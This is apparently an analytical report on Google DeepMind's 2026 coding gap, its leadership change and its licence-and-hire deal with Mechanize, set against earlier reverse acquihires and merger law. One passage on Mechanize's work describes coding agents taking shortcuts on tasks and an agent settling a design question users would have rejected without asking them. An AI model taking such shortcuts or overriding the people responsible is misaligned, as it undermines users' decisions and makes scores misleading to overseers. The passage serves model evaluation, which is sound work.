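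The same engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that constant crunch burns people out. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* also cited company sources who said low morale was partly responsible for the delay. Morale had also suffered for reasons unrelated to coding. More than 580 employees signed a letter against Google's April deal to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher, publicly resigned over the deal.

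In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who had jointly led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper left for Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues followed him. Engineers told Fortune that people were leaving because of generous offers, frustration at trailing on coding benchmarks, and the chance to own shares in a rival before it went public. Losing Shazeer could have slowed Gemini directly, but the AlphaFold scientists' exits are better evidence of the mood among staff than of a loss of coding expertise.

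The named critics were outside Google and mostly judged its results. Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, told Fortune that Google's models significantly lagged on benchmarks for coding agents. On his company's general index, the best released Gemini ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, wrote that Google had to catch up on coding to be competitive. He thought Hassabis cared more about other research, such as world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* quotes two former Google researchers, Peter J. Liu and Rohan Anil, who were more pessimistic but gave little explanation.

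A Google spokesperson disputed parts of this, saying that researchers regularly move between companies and rejecting an engineer's claim that Hassabis was seldom seen near the Gemini team. But the spokesperson accepted that Google needed to improve at coding and agents. The account of how the gap arose depends on a few anonymous employees, who may have wanted more support for their own project.

### 5 August 2026

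On 5 August, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told staff that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of DeepMind. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily leadership as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. Some engineers saw the change as a further loss of independence from Google's headquarters in California, though Google said that DeepMind would keep control of its research.

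Jeff Dean, whom press reports had earlier named as a backer of Mechanize, left Google on the same day after 27 years. He and three senior colleagues founded Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google is an investor in the company and its cloud supplier. Alphabet's shares fell about 5%, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected.

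That evening, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) repeated Business Insider's report of the Mechanize talks. Four people already knew enough about the talks to describe them, so Google had presumably started them before the announcement, while Hassabis was still in charge. The timing still made the deal look like a response to the upheaval.

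Neither Pichai nor Hassabis presented the change to staff as a response to failure. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that he believes artificial general intelligence is close and wants time to influence how it turns out. He added that Kavukcuoglu and other leaders had been running Gemini "for a while". A source told Axios much the same, so the announcement may have changed titles more than daily work.

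Pichai listed Google's strengths as its talent, its computing power and products that bring AI to more people than any other company's. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, developers had downloaded Google's open Gemma models over 900 million times, and demand for the Flash models was high. He wrote that Google was also "super focused on the areas where we need to improve", but he did not name those areas.

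These are real advantages, and Hill-Smith thought Google could do very well in AI even without the best model, because it owns the chips, the cloud service and the applications. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on having the best models. But none of Pichai's figures measures coding. The figure of 950 million users fits the anonymous engineer's account fairly well, since Google had concentrated on chat and search and had done well there.

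### What a team like Mechanize's could fix

A general shortage of computing power is the least convincing explanation for the coding gap. Anthropic trains and runs Claude partly on chips that Google designed, and Google has far more of them than it sells to Anthropic. Google may still have assigned too few chips to coding, but that was up to its managers. Recruits from Mechanize could help only indirectly, by reducing the computing power wasted on faulty tasks.

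The best-supported explanation is that Google started late. Three engineers gave it, and Google conceded the weakness. The dates also fit, since neglecting this work in the summer of 2025 would have had little effect on Gemini 3 Pro that November and much more on the models of 2026. One of the engineers said coding was in "big focus" by August, so Google had already changed its priorities. According to The Next Web, the deal appealed to Google because licensing finished tasks and hiring people who already knew how to make more would save time.

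The evidence that Google lacked good training environments is indirect. Nobody quoted by Fortune or Axios said it did, and Google was already buying environments from other suppliers. But its models did best on contest problems and general reasoning, and worst on long jobs in real software. A lab would see that pattern if it had plenty of problems with checkable answers but too few realistic software tasks, or if it had good tasks but used them too little. Anthropic and OpenAI probably had another advantage, since millions of developers were showing them every week where their agents failed. Mechanize's engineers look for such failures deliberately, which could partly make up for Google's coding agents having fewer users.

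Ten engineers who each built one task a week would add only about 500 tasks a year. The recruits would help Google far more by repairing faulty graders in its existing tasks and telling other teams which skills to train next.

Google was making progress without Mechanize. The blog post *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports a score of 49% on DeepSWE for that model, up from 37% for Gemini 3.5 Flash two months earlier. By September, Gemini 3.8 Flash had reached 73.7%, almost level with Claude Opus 5, according to Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*. Better training evidently could close much of the gap, but these gains make it harder to argue that Google needed Mechanize to close it.

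Hiring a few more engineers would not shorten the 60-hour weeks much, settle the argument over the Pentagon or stop Google from confusing the users of its developer tools. Large payments to newcomers might also annoy the staff whom Google was paying bonuses to keep. Pichai's reorganisation addressed one of these problems more directly, by putting Kavukcuoglu in charge of both the Gemini models and the teams that build products for developers.

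## Hiring and licensing in place of buying companies (2024 to 2026)

Google chose a licence-and-hire deal with Mechanize instead of buying the company or recruiting its engineers one at a time. Lawyers call this a reverse acquihire, after the older "acquihire", in which a company buys a startup mainly for its people. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, describes such deals as an increasingly common way for big technology companies to get scarce AI talent, often without a formal merger review.

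### How the money reaches investors and staff

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the startup behind a chatbot called Pi, is the best documented. The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated it and published a list of the contracts. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team in March 2024, including co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also signed four agreements:

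- A non-exclusive licence covered Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement. Microsoft said it needed this so that the recruits could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit.
- In a waiver, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
- A larger line of credit let Inflection borrow more from Microsoft, with fewer restrictions on how it spent the money.
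- Under a transition agreement, some of the recruits would give Inflection technical help for a limited time.

The CMA removed the sums from the published decision. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* puts them at $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the promise not to sue. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer purchases no shares, so it pays a licence fee to the startup, which passes the money on to its investors. Google's fee for the coding tool Windsurf went to shareholders as a dividend, according to Walker (2025), in *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*. A startup can also use the fee to buy back its own shares, as Character.AI probably did after its deal with Google. Sisco (2025), in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots*, reports that Character.AI's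 investors were to sell their shares at a price that valued the company at $2.5 billion, while Google says it owns no stake.

The people who move get new salaries and share awards from their new employer, and press reports often add these to the licence fee. The reported total is therefore not a valuation of the company, because much of it may be pay. Investors received half of the $2.4 billion in the Windsurf deal, according to the TechCrunch article *More details emerge on how Windsurf’s VCs and founders got paid*. The other $1.2 billion presumably went mostly to the people Google hired. Google took about 50 of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees, so the average would be around $24 million each, though the founders probably got far more.

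What staff who stay behind receive depends on the shares they already own. Startups usually pay people partly in share options, which are earned ("vest") over several years, with none vesting in the first year. Suppose an engineer joined six months ago with options on 0.1% of the company. If a buyer paid $1 billion for the company and let all options vest at once, she would get about $1 million, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. If the company instead received a $1 billion licence fee and paid it out as a dividend, she would get nothing, because she doesn't own any shares yet. She would keep her options, but the company would have lost its founders and paid out its cash.

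The startup keeps its name, product, customers and technology. The value of these assets depends on who is left to work on them. The CMA found that AI technology can quickly become obsolete without a skilled team to keep developing it.

### Five deals and what happened to the startups

| Deal | Reported sum | Who moved | What happened to the startup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Almost the whole team | Turned to business customers |
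| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and some researchers | Continued under new leaders |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The founders and perhaps 50 people in all | Cognition bought it within days |
| Google and Hume AI, January 2026 | Undisclosed | The chief executive and about seven engineers | Continued under a new chief executive |
| Google and Contextual AI, May 2026 | About $100 million | The chief executive and other researchers, more than 20 in all | Unclear |

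Less than a year before the deal, Inflection had raised about $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, according to *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework* (2026), an article from the US National Association of Attorneys General. After the deal, a new chief executive, Sean White, concentrated on selling to businesses, and Inflection offered its AI model to other companies. In August 2024 it limited free use of Pi to save computing power and let users export their conversations. Inflection survived, but the staff who left took its original plan of "creating a personal AI for everyone" to Microsoft.

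Character.AI lets users chat with imitations of almost any person or character. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google to start it. Calcalist, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Google considered Shazeer's return the main reason for paying so much. He left again in June 2026, less than two years after returning.

Hume AI, which makes software that recognises emotions in voices, lost far fewer people. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals* reports that chief executive Alan Cowen and around seven engineers left to improve Gemini's voice features, and calls the deal "a covert takeover with extra steps". That seems too strong here, because Hume clearly still had a business to run. According to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026), it had raised $74 million, had customers such as BMW and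 Toyota, and projected revenue of $100 million for 2026. That projection was the company's own, made at the time of the deal, when it needed to reassure customers. HIT Consultant's *Hume AI Taps Appen Veteran Andrew Ettinger as CEO* (2026) reports that Andrew Ettinger, previously the chief revenue officer of the data company Appen, took over as chief executive.

Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reports that Contextual AI's chief executive, Douwe Kiela, was among the researchers who joined Google DeepMind. Google agreed to pay Contextual about $100 million, or less than $5 million for each person who moved, compared with around $48 million per person in the Windsurf deal. Prices evidently depend on much more than headcount, including how badly the buyer wants particular people and how much the investors expect to get back.

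### The staff Windsurf left behind

OpenAI had offered $3 billion to buy Windsurf. The purchase fell through, partly because Microsoft would have gained access to Windsurf's technology through its relationship with OpenAI, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. On Friday 11 July 2025, news broke that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and others were going to Google instead. Jeff Wang, the head of business, became interim chief executive of the remaining company.

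Windsurf's employees had been expecting a payout from the sale to OpenAI. TechCrunch later reported that those hired within the previous year got nothing from the Google deal. According to Carta's *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All*, most of the staff had probably been there for less than a year, though those with vested shares were apparently going to be paid for them. Investors left more than $100 million in the company. Split equally, that would have been about $500,000 for each of the 200 remaining employees, but they had no guarantee of receiving it.

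Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, called Windsurf after five o'clock that Friday and signed an agreement to buy it on Monday morning. The deal included Windsurf's intellectual property, product, trademark and whole remaining team, according to Windsurf's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025). Cognition also dropped the requirement that staff work for a year before any of their shares vested, and it sped up vesting, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*.

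The remaining staff did better than they had feared that Friday because of Cognition, not the terms of Google's deal. They also still had a product to sell, with hundreds of thousands of daily users and, according to Wang, revenue from businesses that was doubling every quarter. Two hundred people at a startup without a popular product would have been in a much weaker position.

Danco (2025) argues in *A startup is a bundle, and Windsurf broke the bundle* that founders who leave their staff and company behind damage the trust that founders in general need to persuade people to work with them and invest in them. Someone who accepts shares instead of a higher salary is betting that the founders will get rich only if the employees do well too. Once founders can be paid separately, employees have reason to ask for more cash, or for contracts that treat a large licence deal as a sale and let their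 options vest.

The other deals support this objection less. Microsoft hired nearly everyone at Inflection, so few people were left behind, and Hume's remaining staff still had a company that expected substantial sales. Employees risk the most when the buyer takes a small part of the team and pays out most of what the company is worth, as Google did at Windsurf.

### What companies have to report in the US

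The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger or acquisition to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing it. Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026* gives the current minimum deal size as $133.9 million, in force since 17 February 2026. The previous minimum was $126.4 million.

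Deals worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million need to be filed only if the companies are also large enough. Roughly, one side must have at least $267.8 million in annual sales or assets, and the other at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the companies' size doesn't matter. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* sets out these figures and the filing fees. The fee for a $1.5 billion purchase, the least that Google was reportedly discussing for Mechanize, would be $440,000. That would be negligible for a company of Google's size, so any wish to avoid filing must come from the delay and the scrutiny.

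The payments to Character.AI and Windsurf were each about 20 times the current minimum, but the law covers only the purchase of assets, voting shares, or a controlling interest in a business that isn't a corporation, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). An employer doesn't own its employees, so hiring them is not normally the purchase of an asset. Under a non-exclusive licence, the startup still owns the technology. One reason to make the licence non-exclusive is that an exclusive licence can count as buying an asset, because it may bar everyone else, including the owner, from using the technology.

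The law still bars companies from structuring a transaction to escape notification, and a regulator that finds they have done so can disregard the form of the contracts. If a deal would have exceeded the threshold had it been an ordinary purchase of assets, WilmerHale advises companies to consider keeping a record of why they decided not to report it, presumably because the firm expects regulators to ask.

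Regulators can also challenge deals that companies did not have to report. Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans acquisitions of any size whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The National Association of Attorneys General article argues that this wording suits cases involving startups, because courts have long used it to assess likely future competition as well as current competition.

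It illustrates this with two cases. In *United States v. General Dynamics*, the Supreme Court considered the purchase of a coal producer with a large share of past output. The producer's remaining coal was depleted or already committed to customers, so its past output overstated how strongly it could compete, and the Court allowed the companies to rely on that. In *FTC v. Illumina* (2023), an appeals court accepted that companies were already competing to develop blood tests for many kinds of cancer, although only one had begun to sell one. Likewise, sales figures can understate the importance of a startup with a strong team.

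A regulator would still have to show what the startup would probably have become without the deal, which is difficult because many promising startups fail and others change direction. The regulator would presumably also have to persuade a court that job offers and a licence together amount to an acquisition. The article accepts that such deals can help competition, for example by getting a startup's technology into use sooner.

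### Why the UK called the Inflection deal a merger

The CMA has set out its reasoning in more detail than any other regulator. UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, so it doesn't have to be a whole company.

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only separate ingredients that any company can obtain on the open market. It said that staff had decided individually to resign and accept its offers, that others had stayed or gone elsewhere, and that the deal did not depend on a minimum number accepting. It added that Inflection still owned its technology and was free to use it as it wished. Microsoft also said the recruits now worked on its own assistant, Copilot, and that it had not taken over Inflection's business model.

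The CMA rejected this because the recruits had arrived as a working team. They already shared projects, priorities and methods, which Microsoft could not have got by hiring the same number of people who had never worked together. At Microsoft they continued at least part of their work from Inflection, building AI products for consumers. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have been enough to make the deal a merger, even without the licence.

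UK law also required the companies to have a large enough presence in the country. The CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's activities because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. On that basis, Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of UK chatbot visits, though Inflection contributed less than five percentage points.

On 4 September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal anyway. Pi had a very small share of users and had struggled to keep or increase it. Competitors saw little threat in its emotional intelligence, the feature meant to set it apart, and they could copy whatever users liked. Businesses that had considered Inflection's model found nothing that made it more attractive than established rivals' models.

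The CMA found that hiring a team can be a merger, but that this one did no harm. A deal involving a startup with a more successful product could get a different result. But the CMA opened its formal inquiry on 16 July, almost four months after Microsoft announced the hires, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). The staff were already working for Microsoft by then, so the regulator could hardly have ordered them all to go back even if it had found a problem. A notification system deals with this by making companies wait before they combine, so it matters whether the system covers these deals.

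### US inquiries, including one into Google

In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured its deal with Character.AI to avoid merger review. The department could also consider whether the deal itself harmed competition. The inquiry was at an early stage, and the department had not accused Google of wrongdoing. A Google spokesperson said the company was happy to answer regulators' questions and pointed out that Character.AI remained separate (the full reply is in Sisco).

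The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency was "beginning to examine" such deals to make sure companies were not using them to avoid merger review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). He didn't think a single rule could cover all of them but said the FTC might issue guidance. Mark Meador, another commissioner, was more concerned about companies hiring people to keep them from rivals. According to WilmerHale, he called this "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor".

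The next month, Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal wrote to both agencies, citing Google's deal with Windsurf among others. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), they complained that the deals appear designed to evade antitrust scrutiny and could concentrate the technology industry further. Ferguson is a Republican, so people in both parties share the concern.

In December 2025 the chip company Nvidia announced the largest deal of this kind, a $17 billion non-exclusive licence from Groq, a startup that makes AI chips. Nvidia also hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives. The Justice Department began investigating soon afterwards and has formally asked Nvidia for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

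European regulators could also become involved. In August 2025 the outgoing head of the European Commission's competition department reportedly said the Commission was encouraging EU countries to refer such deals to it when the deals were too small to meet its own thresholds.

US companies that hire a startup's staff and license its technology instead of buying it face a real but limited legal risk. The agencies have the power to act and have said they are looking at these deals. Google still made such deals with Windsurf, Hume, Contextual and Mechanize after the Character.AI inquiry became public, so it evidently thought the benefits were worth the risk of a fine.

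### Speed and the waiting period

Supporters of these deals say they are faster than buying a company. AI models improve within months, so a long wait for approval could make the technology, including Mechanize's tasks, less useful and give key staff time to accept other offers.

*Cognition AI to Acquire Windsurf After Google Licensing Deal* reports that Cognition agreed to buy the whole of Windsurf within three days of Google's licensing deal with the startup. So lawyers can draw up an outright purchase very quickly, and the delay comes from the waiting period after signing, which only larger deals need, and any investigation that follows. Much of the speed of hiring and licensing deals therefore comes from avoiding this review, which is what the critics object to.

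Avoiding notification can't be the only motive, though. Google's reported payment to Contextual was below the $133.9 million minimum for a filing, although buying the whole company might have cost more. In the same week as the Hume deal, Google bought the startup Common Sense Machines outright, and its team joined Google DeepMind. The startup had about 12 employees and a last known valuation of $15 million, far too small to need a filing.

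A buyer may not want the rest of the company. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The same reasoning could apply to Google and Windsurf. Google launched its own coding tool, Antigravity, four months after the Windsurf deal, and Mohan now runs it, according to The Next Web. Buying all of Windsurf would have brought in a competing product and about 200 people whom Google hadn't chosen to hire. This is a reasonable business motive, but a regulator can't infer from it whether the deal reduced competition.

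### Competition after the deal

A non-exclusive licence lets the startup keep serving the buyer's rivals. In the clearest example, Cognition, which competes with Google in coding agents, bought Windsurf's intellectual property just after Google had licensed it. Inflection also offered its model to other businesses after Microsoft had licensed it.

A non-exclusive licence lets a startup keep using its technology, but it doesn't replace the people who would have built the next version. Inflection still had its model, but within months it was limiting use of its chatbot. Windsurf lost its founders and research team and gave up its independence within three days. Hume is in a better position because it lost only a few people. Regulators can therefore judge a startup's future better from how many people leave, and how important they are, than from whether the licence is non-exclusive.

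Unlike most of these companies, Mechanize supplies AI labs instead of competing with them for users. The deal could leave Google's rivals without a good supplier, or force them to buy from a weaker one. It does them little harm if they can still buy tasks of the same quality from Mechanize or its competitors.

Defenders of the deals also point out that engineers should be free to take better jobs. Microsoft told the CMA that hiring from other companies is an important part of a competitive labour market. This is a strong argument against rules that would stop people from changing jobs, but it describes what Microsoft did less well, because an ordinary employer doesn't pay a company and its shareholders $30 million not to sue over the hiring.

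Google's record gives little support to Meador's fear that companies hire talented people in order to waste their talent. Google put Shazeer in joint charge of Gemini and Mohan in charge of Antigravity. Shazeer's departure also shows that recruits can leave, but he went to another leading lab, which doesn't restore the independent startup he had left for Google.

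## The talks, the terms and the price (August and September 2026)

Business Insider first reported the Mechanize talks on 5 August 2026. Four people familiar with them described a package worth more than $1.5 billion, in which Google would hire some of the startup's staff and license its technology. Mechanize had announced a valuation of $500 million 103 days earlier. On 11 September, Business Insider reported that the deal was complete. Google and Mechanize have not published the final price.

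### From talks to a finished deal

In early August, Google and Mechanize had not yet decided whether to sign, which employees would move or what the licence would cover, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider story. Both companies declined to comment to Business Insider, and neither immediately replied when PYMNTS requested comment for *Google Eyes $1.5 Billion Mechanize Deal to Enhance AI Coding*.

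Gonzales (2026) wrote in *Google's $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight* on 25 August that the talks were advanced but that no completed agreement had yet been publicly announced. Besiroglu may already have been at Google by then, because IT之家 reports that his LinkedIn profile dates his move to Google DeepMind to August. Recruits can start as soon as they sign their employment contracts, with no merger waiting period.

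More than ten engineers also moved, and Guive Assadi became chief executive of the continuing company. It is unclear what happened to the other two founders, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. IT之家 writes that Mechanize lost its "founding team", which could include them, but names only Besiroglu.

| | Talks, as reported in August | Completed deal, as IT之家 reported it in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
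| Price | More than $1.5 billion | No final figure |
| Licence | Non-exclusive, scope undecided | No details |
| Staff | Some of about 35 people | Besiroglu and more than ten engineers |
| Their work at Google | Evaluating and developing models | Mainly midtraining |
| Mechanize | Keeps its technology and stays independent | Continues under Assadi |

IT之家 also says that the financial terms are "now public", but the only sum it gives is the $1.5 billion from the talks. "Now" is probably a slip for "not", because in the same sentence IT之家 reports what Google was believed to have discussed earlier, which would be odd if the real figure were available.

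Google was a little more open about its Windsurf deal. It issued a statement naming the two co-founders it was hiring and said it was not taking a stake, but refused to discuss financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). The public account of how the Mechanize deal was completed seems to come from Business Insider's reporting and a LinkedIn profile.

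Google's parent, Alphabet, may never disclose the price in its accounts either. Google had revenue of $114 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to CRN's *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader*. A payment of $1.5 billion is about 1.3% of that, so Alphabet could easily include it in a larger total without mentioning Mechanize.

### Why "acquisition" is the wrong word

In a post on X, the investor Deedy Das called the proposed deal an acquisition, as did many headline writers. A company that acquires another buys its shares or assets and then owns its products and future profits. Google acquired Common Sense Machines in this way in January 2026.

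Under the terms reported in August, Mechanize's shareholders keep their shares, and the company keeps its technology and can license the same tasks to OpenAI or Anthropic. Google would have no claim to Mechanize's future profits, and it would get the tasks Mechanize builds in future only if the licence covers them. The Next Web describes the licence as a purchase of finished work and the hiring as a way to keep new work coming.

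Although Google did not buy Mechanize, it got much of what a buyer would have wanted if the people who left were the ones who made the company valuable. The UK's merger regulator reasoned this way about Microsoft and Inflection, but Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, while Google seems to have hired about half of Mechanize's or less.

Calling the deal an acquisition also leads people to misread the $1.5 billion as Google's valuation of the company. The Next Web, citing RuntimeWire, describes the figure as the value of the whole arrangement, which could include licence fees, salaries, and payments to founders and investors. SiliconANGLE instead presents about $1.5 billion as the price of a licensing agreement, with the hires included.

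Reports also differ on what the $2.4 billion in the Windsurf deal covered. PYMNTS describes it as licensing fees, while Baystreet's *Google Moves Forward on New Hire* cites a person familiar with the deal who said it covered both licensing fees and compensation. The second version fits the later report that investors received only half.

### Three times the valuation and $43 million a head

The $1.5 billion figure is three times the $500 million valuation that Distill Intelligence dates to 24 April, and works out to about $43 million per employee for a staff of about 35. Neither number is a good guide to what anyone received.

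Google didn't hire all 35. If 15 people moved, which is a reasonable guess based on "more than ten engineers" plus Besiroglu, the figure rises to $100 million each. But only part of the money is pay, and the split is unknown. The table shows three possible splits. Its last column gives the amount that would go to the investors who put in $9.1 million in April, assuming that they own 1.8% of the company and have no special rights, and that Mechanize passes on everything it receives to shareholders.

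| Share of the $1.5 billion that is pay | Average for each of 15 recruits | Left for Mechanize and its shareholders | April investors' part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $20 million | $1.2 billion | $21.8 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $750 million | $13.7 million |
| 80% | $80 million | $300 million | $5.5 million |

So the same headline could mean that the April investors more than doubled their money within months, or that they got back about 60% of it plus shares in a smaller company. They break even only if shareholders get at least $500 million, a third of the total. Their return would match the "three times the valuation" figure only if none of the money were pay.

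Individual payouts also differ widely from the average. Besiroglu ran the company and presumably owns a large part of it, so he could receive money both as a shareholder and as a new Google employee. A recent hire with no vested shares would get only a new salary and share award. Large technology companies usually spread such awards over several years, so the $1.5 billion may include money that Google won't pay if people leave early.

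With those warnings, Google's two other recent deals give some sense of scale:

| Deal | Reported sum | People who moved | Sum per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | About 50 | $48 million |
| Contextual AI, May 2026 | $80 million to $100 million | More than 20 | Less than $5 million |
| Mechanize, August–September 2026 | More than $1.5 billion in the talks | Perhaps 15 | $100 million |

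The range for Contextual AI combines the $100 million that Bloomberg Law reported with the $80 million to $90 million from Reuters' source, according to Benzinga's *Google DeepMind pays up to 90 million to hire Contextual AI talent*. Contextual had raised $80 million in 2024, so the deal was worth about enough to repay that round. The sum discussed for Mechanize was about 165 times what the startup had raised in April, so Google clearly wasn't just refunding the investors.

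Windsurf is the closer comparison, since both startups worked on coding and both deals were worth billions. But Windsurf had a popular product, and OpenAI's recent $3 billion offer for the company gave both sides a starting price. Mechanize had no consumer product, and the reports don't mention a competing offer. If the final price was near $1.5 billion, Mechanize probably cost the most per person hired of the three.

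### What market prices would explain

The simplest explanation for the price is that few people can do what Mechanize's engineers do. Mechanize tells job applicants that they will write little code. Its engineers mostly direct coding agents, then read transcripts of other agents' attempts at their tasks to find out why those attempts failed. The company says reading comprehension and "theory of mind" are surprisingly important, because an engineer has to predict how a model will interpret a prompt and where it will take shortcuts.

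In one of its examples, the agent was told to push its work to the main branch (the primary version of a project's code) when it was done. The agent copied the repository and pushed the work to the copy's main branch. The grader checked the original, found no change and gave a score of zero. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the model couldn't do the job, when the fault was an ambiguous instruction.

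Mechanize wants tasks that expose real weaknesses. For example, an agent might settle an important design question in a way its users would have rejected, when it should have asked the people responsible. Every task must come with an explanation, based on many transcripts, of why leading models fail at it.

This experience suits both kinds of work that the recruits reportedly do at Google. People who evaluate models have to work out whether a poor result is due to a weak model or a bad test. When a lab uses records of successful attempts for midtraining, somebody has to check that the attempts succeeded. The reports from August and September may therefore describe two parts of the same job, though Google's plans could have changed between them.

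But scarce skill alone doesn't explain the reported price of $1.5 billion. If Google had hired 15 of the engineers directly for four years and paid each $2 million a year, at least five times the salary Mechanize advertised for ordinary software engineers, it would have spent $120 million. Buying 2,000 finished tasks, probably more than Mechanize had made, at the rare top price of $20,000 each would have added $40 million. The total of $160 million is about 11% of the reported price.

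The leaders would have cost more than the engineers, and hiring people one at a time might have brought lawsuits or split up the team. A group that already works together is also worth more than the same number of strangers. These factors could plausibly double or triple the $160 million, but a gap of $1.3 billion is hard to explain this way.

The skill may not stay scarce either. Mechanize aims to have new hires producing real tasks as quickly as possible, and it didn't require machine learning experience even from senior engineers. It already automates part of the process and expects to automate more. Google could have acquired the skill in other ways, but they would have taken longer, so it was probably paying a lot for speed.

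### A small gain across a large business

Google could afford to pay far more than market rates because a better coding model would help so much of its business. Its cloud division, which sells Gemini to companies, took in $17.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025, 48% more than a year earlier. That is an annual rate of more than $70 billion.

Suppose better coding models raised cloud revenue by 1%, or $700 million a year, and Google kept 30% of that as profit. It would earn $210 million a year and need about seven years to recover $1.5 billion. With a 3% gain, it would need less than two and a half years. The estimate leaves out the benefit to Google's own programmers and the customers who might otherwise have moved to a rival.

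Google also expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. The Mechanize deal would cost about as much as three days of that spending. If a tenth of the spending went on training models, the recruits would have to make that tenth about 8% more productive to save $1.5 billion in a year. This is a lot to ask of 15 people, but they would have several years to do it, and Google made the deal to improve its models rather than to save money on them.

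This explanation is weak because it would justify almost any price. Even a small percentage of Google's revenue is a large sum, so the same reasoning would support paying $3 billion. It also attributes the whole improvement to the recruits, although Gemini's coding scores were already rising before the recruits could have had much effect. The size of Google's business limits what it could sensibly pay, but how close the price came to that limit depended on how badly Google needed the deal and what alternatives Mechanize had.

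### Rivals, pressure and the risk of overpaying

Mechanize could have carried on alone or taken money from another lab. Google had good reason to worry about the latter. Nolan reports that Google's own engineers blamed recent departures partly on aggressive poaching by cash-rich rivals. The deal keeps Besiroglu and his colleagues from working for OpenAI or Anthropic while they work for Google.

A non-exclusive licence was a poor way to keep Mechanize from Google's rivals, though Google may have avoided an exclusive one because of merger law. There is little direct evidence that Google wanted to keep Mechanize from them. In the Windsurf deal, by contrast, Google hired the leaders of a company that OpenAI had been about to buy.

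Other events also suggest that Google was under pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, prominent researchers had left, and Axios called DeepMind's leadership change the biggest shake-up of AI executives since OpenAI briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023. The talks had presumably begun before that change, but Google had been struggling with coding for months.

Gonzales notes that Mechanize would be Google's second billion-dollar attempt to improve at AI coding. The reported sums for Windsurf and Mechanize total at least $3.9 billion. Google had spent $2.4 billion on Windsurf and was still behind, so it might well pay too much for the next solution, but it might also have learned something useful from the first attempt. The Windsurf team gave Google a tool for developers, but the tool could only be as good as the model inside it, which Mechanize's people know how to improve.

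Google had faced the same criticism over the $2.7 billion Character.AI deal that brought back Noam Shazeer. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, praised Shazeer but asked whether he was "20 times as good as other people", according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. Google employees working on AI said they didn't know what the company would do with the licensed technology. The licence in that deal seems to have been mainly a way to pay for people.

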